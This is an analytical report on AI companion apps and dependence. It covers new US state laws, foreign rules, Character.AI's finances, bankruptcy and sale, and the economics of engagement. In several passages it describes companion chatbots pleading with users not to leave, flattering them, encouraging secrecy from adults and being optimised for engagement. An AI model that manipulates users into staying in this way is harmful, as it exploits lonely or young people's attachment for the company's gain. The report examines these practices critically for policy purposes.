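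The laws may not produce better evidence. From July 2027, California will collect annual figures on how often companies refer users to crisis services, but not on how many users stop chatting after a reminder.

California may also have no break reminder for the first half of 2027. The final text of Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's extra duties for minors, including the break reminder, and sets no later start date for the deletion. The deletion therefore appears to take effect on 1 January, six months before the replacement duties.

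### Crisis protocols and sexual content

All twelve states also require companies to detect suicidal language and refer users to help. Under SB 243, a company may not let its companions talk to users unless it has a protocol for this and publishes the details. From January 2027, Oregon also requires additional intervention, based on clinical expertise, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

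Character.AI's suicide pop-up gave teenagers a phone number but did not alert an adult, a weakness that Adam's Law addresses. When a company has good reason to believe that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Because the company can choose the second option, many parents may still not be told.

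SB 243's rule on sexual content requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from producing explicit images for a known minor or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The rule might not cover a written erotic scene. New York's S9051B would, because it covers any output that describes sexually explicit conduct.

These duties could save lives and prevent abuse, but like Character.AI's early filters, they do little about dependence on a character whose messages are harmless.

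### Age checks and bans for minors

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. It would also make companies tell all users that a chatbot is not human and has no professional credentials. The bill includes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

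The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 30 April 2026, sending it to the full Senate, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In June, two senators introduced a competing bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, whose sponsor cited "unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House has passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

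California lets companies choose whether to admit minors. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone most of the protections designed for children. If it excludes minors, it only has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so. Replika, which says it is for adults only, could therefore comply without changing its daily rewards or relationship levels.

In California, the age check will often happen outside the app. Another state law requires a phone's operating system to collect the user's age during set-up and send apps an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so a companion app would not need an identity document to get the bracket. But if a 14-year-old sets up a phone with a false birthday, every app on it could receive the wrong bracket.

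New York is stricter about stated ages. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lets companies accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Companies must offer at least two ways to check age, one of which either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information collected as soon as the check is done, unless another law requires them to keep it. Character.AI's contractor reportedly keeps identity documents for a week, which would probably have to change.

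From 2027, Connecticut will bar companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if a user tries hard enough, so a cautious company might decide the only safe course is to exclude minors.

### Direct limits on dependence

Adam's Law and S9051B come much closer to regulating dependence itself. The table shows how each treats some of the behaviours and features most likely to increase dependence.

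| Behaviour or feature | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging breaks | Prohibited | Prohibited if it involves an emotional appeal |
| Romantic interest in the child | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Encouraging reliance for emotional support | Prohibited | No separate rule |
| Flattery | Prohibited if excessive | Prohibited |
| Encouraging secrecy from adults | Prohibited | Prohibited |
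| Memory of personal matters | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 | Prohibited after twelve hours or in a new session |
| Push notifications | Off by default | No rule |
| Time limit | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | No rule |

California requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent prohibited behaviour, so a single bad reply does not automatically break the law. Companies must also try to stop companions from claiming to have emotions or a unique understanding of the child, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. A developer could turn this list almost directly into preference pairs for training, using examples of the prohibited behaviours as the rejected replies.

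The time limits are stricter than a reminder because only a parent can change them. They apply even if the parent has never heard of the app, whereas Character.AI's reports for parents required the teenager to invite them. The daily limit covers all the companions that one company controls but not those of its competitors, so a teenager could still spend two hours on one app and two more on another.

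Limiting memory is less certain to reduce dependence, since memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Memory may matter more to a teenager who has confided in the same character for two years, and limiting it could also protect the teenager's privacy.

New York prohibits chatbot replies to minors that suggest the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human or alive, or that it has a personal relationship with the user. These rules affect the basic appeal of a companion app, since a role-play character that follows them could hardly say "I missed you" or claim to be a pirate. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the governor's summary omits the law's rules on flattery, personal opinions and engagement.

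The rule on engagement prohibits only outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could presumably still train a reward model on whether users write back, as Chai did, as long as the guardrails kept working. Neither state requires companies to stop using engagement as a training signal.

Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is narrower. It restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, including romantic bonds and requests for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age.

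California's law has the best chance of producing evidence about which safeguards work. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion that minors can use, a company must assess the risks to them and take steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors must later describe how the company tested its safeguards, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Chai reported annualised revenue of $40 million, so the exemption probably covers most specialist companion companies but not the largest technology companies.

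The risk assessment also covers emotional harm only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". That might exclude a teenager who has lost some sleep and stopped seeing one friend. The standard could also focus the assessment on the average child, although the most dependent users are probably unusually lonely or unwell. Families can sue only for actual harm, which includes emotional harm only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

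### The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits

Regulators can also act under older consumer protection laws. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

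The FTC's inquiry could be more useful than another set of filters because the agency can demand information that outsiders cannot get. This includes any data a company has on how many teenagers chat after midnight, or on how retention changes when a character stops pleading with users to stay.

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026, and Pennsylvania filed its own suit in May. The Kentucky Attorney General accuses the defendants of unfair, deceptive and unconscionable conduct. The complaint alleges that the app exposed children to sexual content, drugs and encouragement of self-harm while the company promised that safety was a "top priority". The Attorney General also objects to characters from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*, and to characters that call themselves therapists and give minors mental-health advice.

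Kentucky's complaint says that Character.AI's founders had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google did not release because of safety concerns. It quotes one founder, Noam Shazeer, as saying that the plan for Character.AI was to "launch as fast as we can". If a court accepts this account, the founders will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risks.

Kentucky also alleges that the app offers a false friendship that preys on children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. This comes closest to an allegation about dependence. But the state would probably have to rely on its unfairness claim, not its deception claim, to cover teenagers who become dependent on a character they know is software.

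States are also suing companies that make general assistants. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states accused OpenAI in October 2026 of hurting children and deceiving adults.

### China, Europe, Britain and Australia

China's internet regulator has treated dependence among adults as a problem in its own right. In December 2025, it published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft would bar companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave when they ask to. The last rule would apply directly to the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

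The draft would also require companies to assess users' emotions, which means analysing very private conversations. The overreliance detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested failed to find the two behaviours closest to dependence, so a company might collect this information and still miss the users who most need help.

The European Union's AI Act has no rules specifically for companion apps. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. That could cover an app that deliberately keeps a lonely teenager from leaving, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm. The act's separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI is much easier to enforce but does much less to address dependence.

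Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, including characters they have made. It therefore applies more clearly to Character.AI than to an app that gives each user a single private companion, although the private companion may create a stronger bond. The act mainly targets illegal content and content harmful to children. Australia's industry codes, which eSafety registered in 2025, also require companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children.

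### Objections over speech, privacy and choice

In the United States, rules on what a character may express are the most open to a free-speech challenge. Courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and New York prohibits opinions and flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of the state's categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Praise for a child's poem could be encouraging or sycophantic, so a company facing a $25,000 penalty may prevent its characters from commenting on poems.

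Supporters can reply that a state is regulating a product sold to children, not a person's opinions. Judge Conway left that question open in the Garcia case. California's limits on time, notifications and memory should be easier to defend than New York's rule on opinions, because they do not depend on what a character says.

Age checks affect adults too, since a company cannot identify minors without checking other users. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans were ineffective for social media, and favors parental controls and targeted safeguards. The privacy objection to age checks is strong when an app demands a passport, but weaker when a phone shares only the user's age bracket. Parental controls do nothing when parents don't know about the app, but California's default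 limits help protect minors in those cases.

Some critics fear that strict rules will deprive teenagers of useful technology. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, because it might have led to a ban on minors' use. In a message quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he wrote that "we cannot prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" by keeping them from these tools. A year later he signed Adam's Law, which lets minors use companions within limits.

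Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State made a similar objection to that state's bill, arguing that its broad definition of a chatbot would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The law prohibits features rather than access, so a company could still offer teenagers a plain homework assistant. The objection is more accurate for companion apps, because the prohibited features are most of what they sell. It is unclear whether teenagers would be worse off without those features, because the trials of chatbots so far have enrolled only adults.

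The American laws largely leave adults free to choose their companions. An adult who passes an age check can still have a jealous, flattering companion that remembers everything. This protects people who enjoy such a character but does little to help those who have tried to stop and failed. A rule requiring characters to accept a goodbye would barely limit adult choice, since it would apply only after the user had chosen to leave.

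## What Character.AI earned and spent before its bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it ended open-ended chat for minors. The ban probably did not cause the bankruptcy. Since at least 2024, the company had been spending far more on computing than it earned, and its monthly revenue peaked nine months after the ban took effect.

Most of the figures come from the declaration that chief executive Colin Adams filed the next day. Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser, and his predecessor had already left, according to Rijo. Adams was probably describing much of this history second-hand. The published numbers are a mix of averages and figures for selected months, so they allow only rough comparisons and are not a full set of accounts.

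### Compute costs and revenue

Character.AI's spending on compute, the computing that runs and trains its models, averaged $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting on the declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on compute, about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, about $2.5 million a month.

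Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month, to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total revenue peaked that month at $5.3 million, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

The next table divides these amounts by monthly users. The 2025 revenue figure comes from PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, which put annualised revenue at about $30 million in the middle of the year and monthly users at 20 million in February.

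| Period | Compute per month | Revenue per month | Users assumed | Compute per user | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8m | $0.6m (January, subscriptions only) | 20m | $0.69 | $0.03 |
| 2025 | $10m | $2.5m (mid-year) | 20m | $0.50 | $0.13 |
| 2026 | $7m | $5.3m (August) | 12m | $0.58 | $0.44 |

These estimates are rough because they compare average compute costs with revenue from a single month, and the 2024 figure of 20 million users is a guess. The compute figures presumably include training, images and video as well as chat. For 2026, the table uses Adams's figure of 12 million users. With Kentucky's January figure of 20 million, compute would cost $0.35 per user and revenue would be $0.27 per user.

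Character.AI's revenue covered about 4% of its compute bill at the start of 2024, 25% in mid-2025 and 76% in August 2026. The company also had to pay its staff, lawyers and other suppliers.

Few users paid for a subscription. Rijo reports about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024, less than 1% of 20 million users. At the standard price of $9.99 a month, subscription revenue of $2.8 million in August 2026 would mean about 280,000 subscribers, or just over 2% of 12 million users. The real number could be higher or lower, since some subscribers may have paid a different price.

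Use was also very heavy, at two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month. On these figures, compute cost about one cent per hour of use, and revenue per hour was slightly less. Both amounts would be higher if many monthly users didn't use the app on a typical day.

### Cost cuts, advertising and PipSqueak 2

Adams wrote that the company cut costs by moving its models to cheaper chips, post-training open models instead of building its own, and reducing staff. Some employees also left because they doubted the company would survive, according to Bot Mutiny. Compute spending fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, but this may be partly because the company had fewer users. If the audience shrank from 20 million to 12 million, compute cost slightly more per user in 2026 than in 2025.

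To bring in new income, the company also launched advertising in mid-2025, added in-app purchases in early 2026, and renegotiated its terms with a large advertising provider that March. Subscriptions and advertising account for the whole $5.3 million in August, so in-app purchases seem to have contributed little, unless the company counted them under one of those headings.

Users complained about the company's cost-cutting. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* reports that Character.AI tightened usage limits for free users and replaced several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2. One user called the new model "lobotomized" and generic, and said it tended to narrate action without taking much part in dialogue. The company's feedback thread on PipSqueak 2 drew about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. The top comment was "I HATE pipsqueak 2. It's way over dramatic, I can't stand it."

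It is unclear how much of the anger was about the model itself, because in the same period the company also added many adverts, new content filters and age checks, and heavily promoted a feature that animates characters in videos. It is also unclear from forum posts how many people cancelled. Users set up several forums to protest or look for alternatives, but the company's revenue was still at its peak that August.

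One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". The poster may have been joking, but a duller character probably does make an app easier to leave. Making characters duller is still a poor way to reduce dependence, because it also spoils the app for people who were using it happily and could cause the kind of grief that Replika's filter did.

The limits for free users were apparently meant to save money, but they may likewise have reduced some people's use. A limit that users can raise or remove by subscribing does little to help dependent users, because they have the strongest reason to pay.

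### Did the loss of minors cause the failure?

Character.AI's revenue was higher in August 2026 than in any earlier month, which suggests that the November 2025 ban did not ruin the company. PYMNTS reported that the company was already looking for a buyer or new funding in 2025 because of its costs, months before it announced the ban.

The revenue from minors also seems too small to have covered the company's losses. Fewer than 10% of users had said they were minors. If those users had supplied 10% of revenue, keeping them would have raised August's revenue from $5.3 million to about $5.9 million. Even if many minors had lied about their age and minors had actually supplied a third of revenue, the total would have been about $8 million. The extra revenue would have covered less than a third of the monthly loss, before subtracting the cost of the compute those users needed.

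Still, the ban may have cost the company money. Advertising was only a few months old when the ban began, so its rapid growth could hide a loss of revenue from teenagers. Adams attributed the growth in subscriptions partly to more marketing, which also costs money. Teenagers were also prominent among the app's most enthusiastic users, and losing them may have made it harder to attract others. Measuring these effects would require monthly revenue by age group from before and after November 2025, but the published figures do not break revenue down by age.

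### Lawsuits, regulators and investors

The company blamed its legal problems more directly. In a court application, it said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash. Its public announcement, *An Update on Character.ai*, also cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". These liabilities arose largely from alleged harm to users, so they could be a cost of making the app unsafe.

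The published figures do not give a total for legal costs, but they allow a rough upper limit. Character.AI had revenue of $5.3 million and lost $8 million to $9 million in August 2026, so its total costs were about $14 million. Compute and staff accounted for about $9.5 million of that, if August was close to the average for the year. That leaves $4 million to $5 million for everything else, including marketing, suppliers and lawyers. Without any of that other spending, the company would still have lost about $4 million that month.

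This fits *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), which describes a company that partly blamed legal costs but was unsustainable even without them. The estimate covers only ongoing costs, so it would miss a large one-off payment, such as the undisclosed settlement with the families.

Lawsuits could have done more damage by scaring away investors, an effect Rijo says the declaration also describes. A company that loses money can survive as long as somebody keeps funding it. Koebler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new cash, while Google and Meta can subsidise AI with their advertising businesses. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, but by 2026 an investor would have had to accept heavy losses and an unknown legal bill.

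It isn't possible to tell whether the families' lawsuits or the company's losses mattered more to investors, because both were already under way when the company sought funding in 2025. Statements from investors who turned it down would help, as would a comparison with a similar company that lost as much money but faced no lawsuits.

### Compute costs before the ban

High compute costs are the best-supported explanation for the bankruptcy. They exceeded revenue in 2024, before the first family sued that October, and again in 2025, before the company announced the ban. Adams wrote that the company had always "struggled with profitability". Compute was the largest reported expense, at 45% of costs according to Rijo. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt.

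The three explanations are partly connected. Compute costs depend on how long people chat, so the same heavy use that worried parents also made the app expensive to run. Age checks and filters also cost money, and lawsuits made it harder to raise funds for computing. The figures show that Character.AI would have been losing money even without the ban or the lawsuits, but not whether it would have gone bankrupt in 2026 or whether an investor would have rescued it.

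Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). This figure is revenue rather than profit, but it makes a general collapse in demand an unlikely cause of Character.AI's failure. Character.AI's finances also do not show that companion apps in general cannot make money.

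### The sale

The company planned from the start to sell itself through the bankruptcy court, and warned that it would wind down the platform if it could not find a buyer willing to run it. Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Because the licence is non-exclusive, whoever buys the platform can use the same technology. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters without permission.

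The court approved rules for the auction on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Ten days later the company accepted an opening bid for the platform from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) puts that bid at $10 million in cash plus some of the company's liabilities. The company also asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) has since identified the owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

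Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer would get the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models. Disney would pay $20 million for its licence and some of Character.AI's legal claims. The two bids total about $52 million, a small fraction of the company's 2023 valuation. The price of the platform is less than four months of losses at August's rate, so the new owner will have to cut costs further, earn more from users or keep putting in money.

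A sale is much easier on attached users than a sudden shutdown. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. If the first buyer drops out, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can take its place. The court has not yet approved either deal. It scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both transactions around 31 December.

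### The dispute over users' chats

The chat histories that attached users want to keep are also extremely private. According to Hong, the proposed sale included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, along with IP addresses, location-related data and the internal risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. A responsible owner might use those scores to protect vulnerable people, but a less responsible one might use them to find the users most likely to respond to a plea to stay.

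In October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for a sale, but the company's draft contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract signed in November would end the company's privacy promises to users when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The coalition, by then 41 states and the District, objected that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those written by minors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, added that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data.

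The company replies that it is selling the platform to an operator, not selling data to a data buyer. The difference is real, because users could not keep their characters unless the data moved too. But a contract that limited what the new owner could do with the chats would be more reassuring. Many people may also not know about the sale. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, the company did not treat its roughly 163 million current and former users as creditors and planned to inform them through blog posts and links in the app. Someone who confided in a character in 2024 and then deleted the app would probably see neither.

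After the auction, the company said that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18 users to the buyer. This answers part of the states' objection, which concerned chats that users had written as minors. But the buyer may still receive chats from minors who gave a false age. It may also receive chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16, because the exclusion, as the company described it, applies to users who are under 18 now.

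The exclusion may also have a downside for teenagers. They could still reread old conversations after the ban, but they will presumably lose them if their accounts don't move to the new owner. The company lets users export their data, so it could reduce the loss by telling teenagers clearly, well before the sale closes, how to save their chats.

Leaving the accounts out of the sale does not remove what the models have already learned from them. Character.AI trains on users' interactions, according to its documentation. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data from the sale, citing cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built with improperly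 obtained information. In 2022, for example, the owner of the children's weight-loss app Kurbo had to destroy any models it had built from the data of children under 13.

Destroying Character.AI's models would be far more disruptive than deleting some accounts. Adults would keep their chat histories, but their characters might no longer sound the same. According to the states' filings, the company told the buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and what consent applied. If those records are good enough, the court could order only the affected models removed. A privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, joined the case on 18 November, less than three weeks before the hearing.

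## Whether reducing dependence is compatible with selling companionship

Character.AI lost money while its average user chatted for two hours a day. A company in that position could save on computing by encouraging shorter conversations, but this would improve its finances only if people who chat less keep paying for about as long as before.

### A simple model of profit per user

Leaving aside staff, marketing and lawyers, a company's profit from one user is roughly

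profit = (p + (a − c)h) × T,

where p is the monthly fee, a is advertising income per hour of chat, c is compute cost per hour, h is hours of chat a month, and T is the number of months the user stays.

Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and chats for 60 hours. Each hour brings in 2 cents of advertising revenue and costs 10 cents of compute, so the company loses 8 cents an hour and keeps $5.20 of the fee. If a safeguard halved the hours, the company would keep $7.60.

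| Subscriber | Profit per month | Months retained | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats for 60 hours a month | $5.20 | 10 | $52.00 |
| Chats for 30 hours, stays as long | $7.60 | 10 | $76.00 |
| Chats for 30 hours, leaves early | $7.60 | 6 | $45.60 |

The company gains financially from the change unless retention falls below about 6.8 months. At these costs, it loses money on anyone who chats for more than 125 hours a month, or about four hours a day. That would give it a financial reason to help its heaviest users cut down, though it might prefer to charge them more.

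Character.AI's actual costs seem to have been much lower. The compute spending that PYMNTS reports for 2026 is about $0.58 per user per month. Ignoring advertising, the company would keep $9.42 a month after compute from a $10 subscriber with average use. Halving that person's hours would raise this to $9.71, but the gain would disappear if they cancelled a 10-month subscription just nine days early. Even for someone who chats four times as much as average, the company would lose money by halving their hours if they then stayed for less than about 8.7 months instead of 10. As compute gets cheaper, a company gains less from shorter chats and has more need to keep each subscriber.

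### When advertising pays for longer chats

Most users pay no fee, so Character.AI profits from them only if adverts earn more per hour of chat than the compute costs. Based on the declaration that Rijo describes, the company earned about $0.21 per user from adverts in August 2026 and spent $0.58 per user on compute. If everyone had chatted half as much, and both amounts had halved, its operating loss that month would have been about $2.25 million smaller, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

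The incentive reverses once advertising income per hour (a) exceeds compute cost per hour (c). If adverts earned 12 cents an hour and compute cost 10 cents, a free user who chatted for 60 hours a month would earn the company $1.20 after compute costs, and halving those hours would cost it 60 cents. Character.AI's advertising income, which had already grown fivefold in 13 months, would have had to nearly triple at the same level of use to reach this point.

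An extra hour of chat may already have earned the company more than it cost, because some compute costs, such as training a model, do not depend on how long users chat. This would be true if replies to users made up less than about 36% of the compute bill.

Adverts can also drive people away. One user complained in a Google Play review that adverts now appeared after only a few attempts to send a message. Character.AI replied in March 2026 that the service was expensive to run and that adverts kept it free. It suggested subscribing, or using "Charms" from the app to buy an hour without adverts. A company that shows too many adverts may therefore raise a but lower T.

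### Shorter chats and weaker bonds

At the same costs, someone who chats for half an hour a night and stays for three years brings in $8.80 a month, or about $317 in total, which makes them a far better customer than the subscriber in the first example. They may be deeply attached to the character without being dependent on it. A company can therefore gain from shorter chats and still want to preserve the bond that keeps people paying.

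Some safeguards, such as dropping manipulative replies to a user's goodbye, would reduce hours of use without obviously weakening that bond. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective of these replies kept people for only about 82 extra seconds. Even if each hour of chat earned a net 2 cents, using that reply every night would bring in just over a cent a month per user. Many conversations also give the app no goodbye to answer. The researchers found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, though the rate exceeded half in very long conversations. A company would lose almost nothing by dropping these replies unless they also make people return on other days, which nobody has measured.

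Other safeguards could shorten T, because a dependent user who recovers may cancel. The cost depends on how many subscribers are dependent and how much longer they stay. In a 2025 survey of British 18- to 24-year-olds by the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, 17% said they had felt dependent on an AI companion, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). This is a rough indication of the share of subscribers who are dependent. If 17% of subscribers were dependent and stayed for 20 months instead of 10, helping them leave as early as everyone else would cut total subscription months by about 15%.

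A profitable company could absorb that loss, but one losing $8 million a month would struggle to. The actual loss could be smaller, since saying in a survey that you feel dependent is a much looser standard than being unable to cut down. It could also be much larger if dependent users buy most of the gifts and upgrades.

### Is attachment the product?

Matthew Bergman, who represented families in the lawsuits against Character.AI, calls the business an "intimacy economy". In his view, social media companies sell attention, while companion companies can charge for the emotional intensity of the relationship. If he is right, a company that trains its characters to encourage less dependence is making its product worse.

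Some developers describe their work similarly. Minh Luong, who built the companion platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the aim was to "just maximise engagement". Seewa AI, a small service run by Noé Campo, allows ten free messages a day and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. If a user sends no messages for several days, an automated system emails them based on their last conversation. Campo gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

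The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this view some support, because people who felt more separation distress were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. But these were stated intentions, and nobody in the trial had to pay. Market data may also support the view, since companion apps' revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025, according to Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream*. Stronger bonds could explain the rise, but so could better models or higher prices.

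In Chai's early experiments, however, the reward model that barely lengthened chats improved retention more than the one trained to prolong them, which suggests that people came back for some reason other than longer conversations.

Bergman's description fits what companies charge for, but it does not show that they need dependent customers. A subscriber may pay for years because they enjoy a character, as they might follow a long-running television series. Reducing dependence conflicts most with selling companionship when people keep paying because they cannot stop, and no company has published how much of its income comes from them.

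### Well-being as the measure of success

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, promised a supportive friend. A company that provided one might not need to choose between profit and users' well-being, since people whose lives improved would have a good reason to renew their subscriptions and recommend the app.

Kirk and colleagues find it encouraging that people grew to like less relationship-seeking models better over the month. However, the trial paid people to return, so it cannot show that these models would keep customers.

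Flourish, the only app in the goodbye audit with no manipulative replies, is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that commits to a social purpose alongside profit. However, De Freitas and co-authors note that it was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons at the time. Its result therefore does not show that a company can support itself with a companion app that doesn't manipulate users into staying.

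Tolan, made by the San Francisco company Portola, has a stronger commercial record. It matches each user with a cartoon alien after a personality interview. In 2025 the company reported more than 3 million downloads, over 100,000 paying users and revenue of more than $1 million a month, according to GeekWire. Revenue per paying user was therefore roughly $10 a month, the same as the fee in the worked example.

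A week after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, *Tolan Raises $30M For The AI Companion It Wants You To Trust* (Konrad, 2026) reported the new funding and put Tolan's audience at about 250,000 people. One user, Robyn Hunt, talks to her alien companion nearly every day, often for an hour. It helps her organise her apartment and talk herself out of purchases she can't afford, and she knows it does not replace people. Nothing in this account suggests dependence, and the app helps her with her life outside it. But the account describes only one satisfied customer, and it appears in an article about the company's successful fundraising.

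Portola also sells companionship through its app Tolan, whose App Store page describes the character as an "Alien Best Friend" that is "Always in your corner" and invites users to discuss their relationships and stress. Replika's users grieved for companions they knew were artificial, so making the character an alien, which is harder to mistake for a person, may not prevent attachment.

The figures are weak evidence on whether Tolan's approach loses it customers. Its audience in October 2026 was at most a twelfth of the downloads it had already reached in 2025, so most people who tried it seem to have left. That may be normal, since De Freitas and co-authors describe high long-run turnover across companion apps. A fair test would compare Tolan with a version of the app whose alien companions behaved more clingily.

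None of these companies has published the effect of a dependence safeguard on retention or revenue. OpenAI has published scores for emotional reliance, but they measure whether ChatGPT's replies follow a policy, not whether subscribers stay.

A companion company could test whether reducing dependence hurts its business by giving a random half of its new subscribers characters trained to accept goodbyes and encourage other friendships. After a year, it could publish how many subscribers in each group renewed and how often they tried and failed to cut down. If renewals were 3% lower with the trained characters and failed attempts were half as common, other companies and regulators would know roughly what the safeguard costs and what it achieves.

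### Adults who choose a close bond

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow adults erotic role-play with ChatGPT by saying the company is "not the elected moral police of the world", eWeek reports. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, ruled out the same feature and called it "very dangerous". Altman's argument also applies to affection. Adults make many choices that others consider unwise, and a company that makes a character less affectionate for everyone overrides users who are happy with the character as it is.

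Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, argue that these bonds should be taken seriously. They object to terms such as "artificial intimacy" because these assume that a relationship with software is inferior. They want designers to consider how an update would affect users' relationships before making it. Their evidence is 14,081 posts from Replika forums between 2017 and the start of 2021. About half contain language they classify as intimate, so people were evidently forming bonds with much weaker chatbots than today's.

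The proportion of posts with intimate language is less informative, because such language seems to have been one of the categories that qualified a post for the sample, which would inflate its share. The keyword list also included "I love", which people may write about a new feature as well as a companion. Replika's sudden introduction of a filter in 2023 left many users grieving, which is better evidence for Vidler and Middleweek's practical advice.

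The argument from choice is convincing for adults who like their companion and could stop if they wanted to. It is much weaker for those who have tried to stop and failed, because the character then makes it harder to act on a choice they have already made. A company would respect that choice better by making it easier to stop.

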